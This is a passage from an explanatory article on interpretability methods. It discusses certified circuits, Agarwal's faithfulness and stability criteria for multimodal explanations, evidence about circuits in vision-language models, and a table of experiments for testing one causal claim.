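By default, it flags any activation with *D* above 2, and treats the result as suspicious if the patch also has at least a tenth of the original effect. The threshold would need adjusting for large vectors. If the 2,560 entries of a residual stream in Gemma 3 4B followed a normal distribution, *D* would be about 51 for a typical unpatched state, so it would flag nearly every activation. The patch would also have a large effect if the explanation were correct, so a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't refute the explanation.

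This problem is particularly relevant to experiments on image and text. When Salazar and colleagues patched all the text tokens, each token's state came from a real run, but the text and image states came from runs on different pictures, so no single picture would have produced the combination. This conflict makes the experiment informative, but the model would rarely encounter it in normal use, and nobody has measured how far it moves later layers from their normal range.

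### Circuits with a stability guarantee

A circuit may also change when researchers replace a few of the examples they used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to guarantee that some components will not. They delete examples at random, run an existing discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A neuron that appears in 990 of the circuits is in, and one that appears in 10 is out. If it appears in 600, the method abstains and leaves it out of the final circuit. With a deletion probability of *p* and a required level of agreement *τ*, the decisions about the first two neurons hold for any set of examples within *r* edits of the original:

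$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues mostly used *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95. These values give 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee holds for one edit with 99.9 per cent confidence. Larger sets of examples allowed guarantees of up to 59 edits.

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate. On ordinary photographs, they kept about a third of a classifier's components and reached 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for standard circuits and 78 per cent for the full network. On a set of difficult photographs, they scored 94 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the full network.

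The last result is evidence against the circuits' faithfulness, although Anani and colleagues present it as evidence that the circuits capture the concept. The full network got nearly all of these photographs wrong, so a circuit that gets them right isn't reproducing what the network does. The test also gave each circuit only pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The language results are easier to interpret. On three text tasks that GPT-2 Small already solved perfectly, the certified circuits matched it with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections than standard ones.

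Certification answers the objection that circuits depend on the choice of examples. It doesn't show that a circuit is unique, since a different discovery method could find another that is just as stable. Anani and colleagues have not yet tried it on multimodal models.

### Three requirements for explanations of image and text

These standards apply to any network. Agarwal proposed three more for models that take several kinds of input (modalities), because a heatmap for the image and a set of highlighted words may both look sensible without showing how the model combined the image and text. In the formulas, *f* is the model's output, *E_m* is the explanation for modality *m*, and *x_−m* is the input with that modality replaced by something neutral, such as a blank picture.

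The first requirement concerns influence. If removing a modality changes the output a lot, the explanation should change too:

$$\Delta f_m = |f(x)-f(x_{-m})|, \qquad \Delta E_m = \|E_m(x)-E_m(x_{-m})\|, \qquad \Delta E_m \ge \alpha_m\,\Delta f_m - \beta_m$$

Suppose the probability of T falls from 0.92 to 0.25 when the strip is blank, a change of 0.67. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1, the explanation has to change by at least 0.235.

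Agarwal's abstract says this requirement measures how removing one modality changes the explanation for another, but the formula compares the removed modality's own explanation before and after the removal. To match the abstract, it would have to use *E_n* for a different modality *n*. With a blank strip, for instance, the word "star" should lose its importance because there is no longer a star to find. The formula also sets only a minimum for how much the explanation must change. For a model like LLaVA-RAD, which hardly uses the X-ray, removing the image barely changes the output, so almost any heatmap would pass. Agarwal writes that the explanation should barely change in such a case, but enforcing that would also require an upper limit.

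The second requirement, synergistic faithfulness, is that the highlighted parts of a modality should be both sufficient and necessary:

$$|f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{keep}})| \le \epsilon_m^{\text{keep}}, \qquad |f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{remove}})| \ge \epsilon_m^{\text{remove}}$$

The "keep" input retains only what the explanation highlights in modality *m*, and the "remove" input lacks only that. Both leave the other modalities unchanged. If the explanation highlights the star's panel, the model should still answer T when it sees that panel alone, and should fail when the panel is missing. But a model that reads whatever letter it can see would also pass, since the first test leaves only one letter. So testing one modality at a time can miss how image and text combine, which the requirement is supposed to capture. Asking about the heart with the same picture would show that the model ignores the question.

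The third requirement is stability. A small change to one modality should cause only a small change in its own explanation and in the explanation for any other modality:

$$\|E_m(x')-E_m(x)\| \le L'_m\,\|x'_m-x_m\|, \qquad \|E_n(x_m+\eta_m)-E_n(x)\| \le L_{n,m}\,\|\eta_m\|$$

In the first formula, *x′* differs from *x* only in modality *m* and has the same meaning. In the second, *η* is a tiny change to modality *m*, and the *L* constants limit how quickly explanations can vary. In one of Agarwal's examples, a slight change to a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle left the caption the same, but the concept "memes" now ranked above "puppy" in the explanation, which is hard to defend. But stability can conflict with faithfulness. If a small change makes the model switch to a backup route and still give the same answer, a faithful explanation of its internal steps has to change.

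### Whether multimodal models have circuits

Agarwal also argued in 2025 that multimodal models have no analogue of circuits, because one modality influences another through pathways that researchers cannot separate. To test internal methods, Agarwal applied the logit lens, which decodes intermediate states into words, to a model that combined graphs with text. The decoded words for the graph tokens hardly changed from layer to layer. This suggests that the logit lens reveals little about such a model, but the test did not search for circuits.

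Later work contradicts Agarwal's claim for vision-language models that have image and text in one sequence. Nikankin and colleagues found sets of components that preserved at least 80 per cent of performance on picture tasks in three models. Gandikota and colleagues went further and identified, in order, the steps that small groups of heads carry out between the word "star" and the letter. One of Agarwal's reasons was that different encoders have no units in common, but in these models image and text tokens pass through the same attention heads in the decoder, and those heads are common units.

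A weaker version of part of the argument still holds. Some of Gemma's picture circuits needed 20 per cent of its components, too many to call a separable part. Qwen3-VL-8B has a second way to get the letter, and no small group of heads determines the next panel in a list. None of these studies traces a circuit from pixels through the vision encoder to a word, and none covers models that combine text with audio or graphs.

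### Testing one sentence

The explanation "It answered T because it read the panel with the star" contains several claims, each of which needs its own experiment because any one could be wrong even if the others are right.

| Part of the claim | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The letter came from the star's panel | Replace the T in the star with a K, then separately change the letters in the other panels | The answer becomes K in the first case and stays T in the second |
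| The star determined the panel | Move the star to another panel and leave the letters where they are | The answer becomes the letter in the star's new panel |
| The model represented the panel's location | Copy the proposed location variable from a run whose answer was elsewhere | The answer becomes the original picture's letter at the copied location |
| It read the letter from that location | Keep the location and copy in image values from a picture with a different letter there | The answer becomes the new letter |
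| The location guided the reading | Change the location variable but hold the reading heads' queries at their original values | The answer stays T |
| The model needs this process or a known backup | Block the reading heads, then also block the backup | The answer fails only when both are blocked |
| The interventions were fair | Compare patched states with normal ones, and repeat with random components and unfamiliar letters | States stay in the normal range, random components do little, and the results carry over |

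Anyone who can send pictures to a model can run the first two experiments. They would catch a model that names the most prominent letter, but they can't distinguish a model that finds the star first from one that links every letter to its shape and then chooses, because both give the same answers. The other experiments require access to the network. With a crop-and-zoom model, researchers could read the coordinates from the log instead of searching for a location variable. Returning a crop with a K in the star would test whether the model read the letter from the crop.

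Gandikota and colleagues ran versions of the third to sixth experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B and got the expected results in most cases. They used random heads as controls but did not report whether the patched states stayed in the normal range.

These results describe how the model usually answers this kind of question, but they don't establish how it produced one particular T. In about a quarter of pairs, patching the gaze heads' queries failed to move the answer to the predicted panel. In those cases the model may have used the copy of the letter in its text tokens, or something nobody has identified. To establish what caused a single answer, a researcher would have to run the patches on that strip.
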